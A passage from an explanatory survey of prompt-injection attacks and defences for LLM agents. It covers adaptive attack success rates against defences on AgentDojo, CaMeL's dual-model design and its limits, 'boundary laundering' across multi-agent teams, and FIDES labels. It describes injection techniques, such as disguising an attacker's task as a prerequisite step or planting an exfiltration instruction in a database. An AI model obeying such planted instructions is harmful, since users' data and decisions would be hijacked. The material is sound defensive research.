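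This table gives the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo cases. The tasks completed are for agents not under attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
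| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested with only that attack would have thought the undefended model was safe.

The attacks needed only a small share of the queries they were allowed. On Gemini without a defence, the median successful search took 13 queries, and MELON raised that only to 20. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. An attacker can do this without guessing spotlighting's random mark, because the injection isn't disguised as text from another source.

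Training did little better. The fixed attack succeeded in 35% of cases against Llama 3.3 70B and 5% against Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model, but the search succeeded in 100% and 96% of cases, respectively. Meta SecAlign did raise the median number of queries the attacker needed from 14 to 37, and it completed more of the users' tasks. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case, usually by imitating a system prompt.

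Nasr and colleagues say defences based on prompting added no robustness. This fits their results for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Each search ran only once and the outcomes varied a lot between runs, so the true reduction may be smaller.

On 29 cases that both the contestants and the search attempted, the contestants as a group succeeded every time, the best individual in 75%, and the search in 69%. Most individual submissions failed. MELON cut the share of successful submissions on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4% in the one task that tested it. Spotlighting cut the share from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4 but doubled it from 10.7% to 21.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning.

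These results show that a determined attacker can nearly always find an injection that works. They are weaker evidence about a stranger who sends one email and never learns what happened. But that stranger can often practice on their own account with the same product, and 13 attempts would take an afternoon.

Developers have since added other defenses. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic, for instance, uses probes on Claude Opus 5's internal activations to flag injected instructions.

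### Planning before reading

A different approach limits the harm if a model confuses data with instructions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't call tools. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. It refers to the quarantined model's output by a label, without reading it.

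Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter uses tags called capabilities to track where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against security policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions that allow or deny the call and give a reason.

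Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. A simplified program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email, returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Reminder", body="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
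```

CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. The privileged model writes all three lines before anyone opens the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
4. The address inherits the untrusted tag, because it came from the email.
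5. The policy for sending mail checks the recipient. If the address is one the user already trusts, the message goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter asks the user.

Now suppose that an attacker wrote the email. The design determines what each attempt could achieve:

| What the email's text tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Make the agent wire money | Nothing, since the program has no payment step |
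| Replace Bob's address with the attacker's | The interpreter asks the user, who may approve it by mistake |
| Replace Bob's address with that of another trusted contact | The reminder goes to the wrong person |
| Stop the quarantined model from finding an address | Bob gets no reminder |

The quarantined model can be completely fooled in all four cases. CaMeL guarantees that fooling it can't add a new step to the program, and that a forbidden value can't pass a policy check. Willison's original design guaranteed only the first, so an attacker could have redirected the message without any check.

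Data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. A user might ask the agent to cancel the meeting if Bob emails to say he is ill. The program then needs a branch for that case, and whoever writes the email decides whether the branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the guarantee to mean that untrusted data may select among the paths in a plan but can't create one.

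### What CaMeL can't do and what it costs

CaMeL doesn't suit a request to deal with whatever is urgent in the morning's email. The privileged model would have to write a program for handling urgent matters before any email had been read. It could add a branch for every likely case, such as paying an overdue invoice, but anyone who can write a convincing email could then trigger that branch. A request to follow the instructions on a web page has the same problem, because the user wants the data to determine the steps.

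Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because in most of their cases the plan doesn't depend on the data, so the attack would have been bound to fail. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the plan depends partly on the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching but completed somewhat fewer tasks. The number it completes depends heavily on whether its policies are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 banking attempts (37.5%) with each of two models, because the rules made many tasks impossible. Randori, the agent introduced in the same paper, completed about twice as many while enforcing its own rules, and CaMeL without policies did about as well as Randori. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, CaMeL with policies completed 7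 of 21.

The split between two models stops most of AgentDojo's attacks, which try to make the agent take a new action. The policies are needed for subtler attacks that change a value, such as the recipient's address. A developer who turns off the policies to recover the lost tasks therefore loses protection that AgentDojo's scores hardly measure.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. Willison reports that CaMeL's designers raise both problems and don't consider prompt injection solved.

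The interpreter also has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor basis for strong guarantees about information flow, partly because errors can change which lines run next. CaMeLoT objects that each policy applies to a single tool call, so a rule about a sequence of calls is hard to express.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the request itself is trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this assumption can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL.

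In their example, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, and another sent messages. An attacker had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated the records as data and did not change their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into a written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the data to the attacker.

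Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team of agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the trusted request and the untrusted values to the next agent separately, and that agent's privileged model never reads the values.

All three arrangements were tested, without security policies, on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% may understate the risk, because an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could directly target the gap that per-agent CaMeL leaves. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

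A user can also make untrusted text pass as trusted by pasting it into a request. Every design in this section separates text by how it arrived, so pasted text counts as the user's. If the user pastes in a stranger's article, as in OpenAI's example, CaMeL's privileged model receives the article as part of the request.

### Labels on information

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an older computer security method that labels data and restricts where it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which applies this method to agents without requiring the whole plan in advance.

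FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. For example, a summary of a public web page and a private contract is both untrusted and private. Fixed rules then determine whether a tool call may use the result. A rule could forbid sending private data to outsiders, or forbid a payment that depends on untrusted data.

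FIDES also labels the conversation. If a tool returns something less trustworthy than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and hides the text from the main model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the agent can't base an action on a variable's contents without further secure processing.

The result depends on correct labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so the FIDES paper inferred them from the tasks. A company would have to label its own data, deciding, for example, whether to trust emails from a regular supplier. If it trusts them, anyone who takes over the supplier's account gains that trust, but if it doesn't, the agent may be unable to pay the supplier's invoices without asking.

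*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes related designs from 11 researchers at companies and universities including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich. The researchers openly give up on agents that can do any task, in exchange for limits that hold regardless of what the model reads.

### Guarantees about actions and about reading

Training and role signals aim to make the model treat a sentence in an email only as data. Nobody can yet guarantee that it will, and adaptive attacks have defeated the defenses that rely on training. CaMeL and FIDES guarantee something narrower, that certain actions can't happen however the model interprets its input. As Damianakis and Psounis point out, the model itself can still confuse instructions with data.

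That confusion still matters when the user relies on what the model writes. Suppose the user asks CaMeL to summarise a contract that contains an instruction, in white text, to leave out a penalty clause. The program reads one file and displays one summary, as the user asked, so it violates no policy. The user may then sign the contract because of a summary that an outsider partly wrote.
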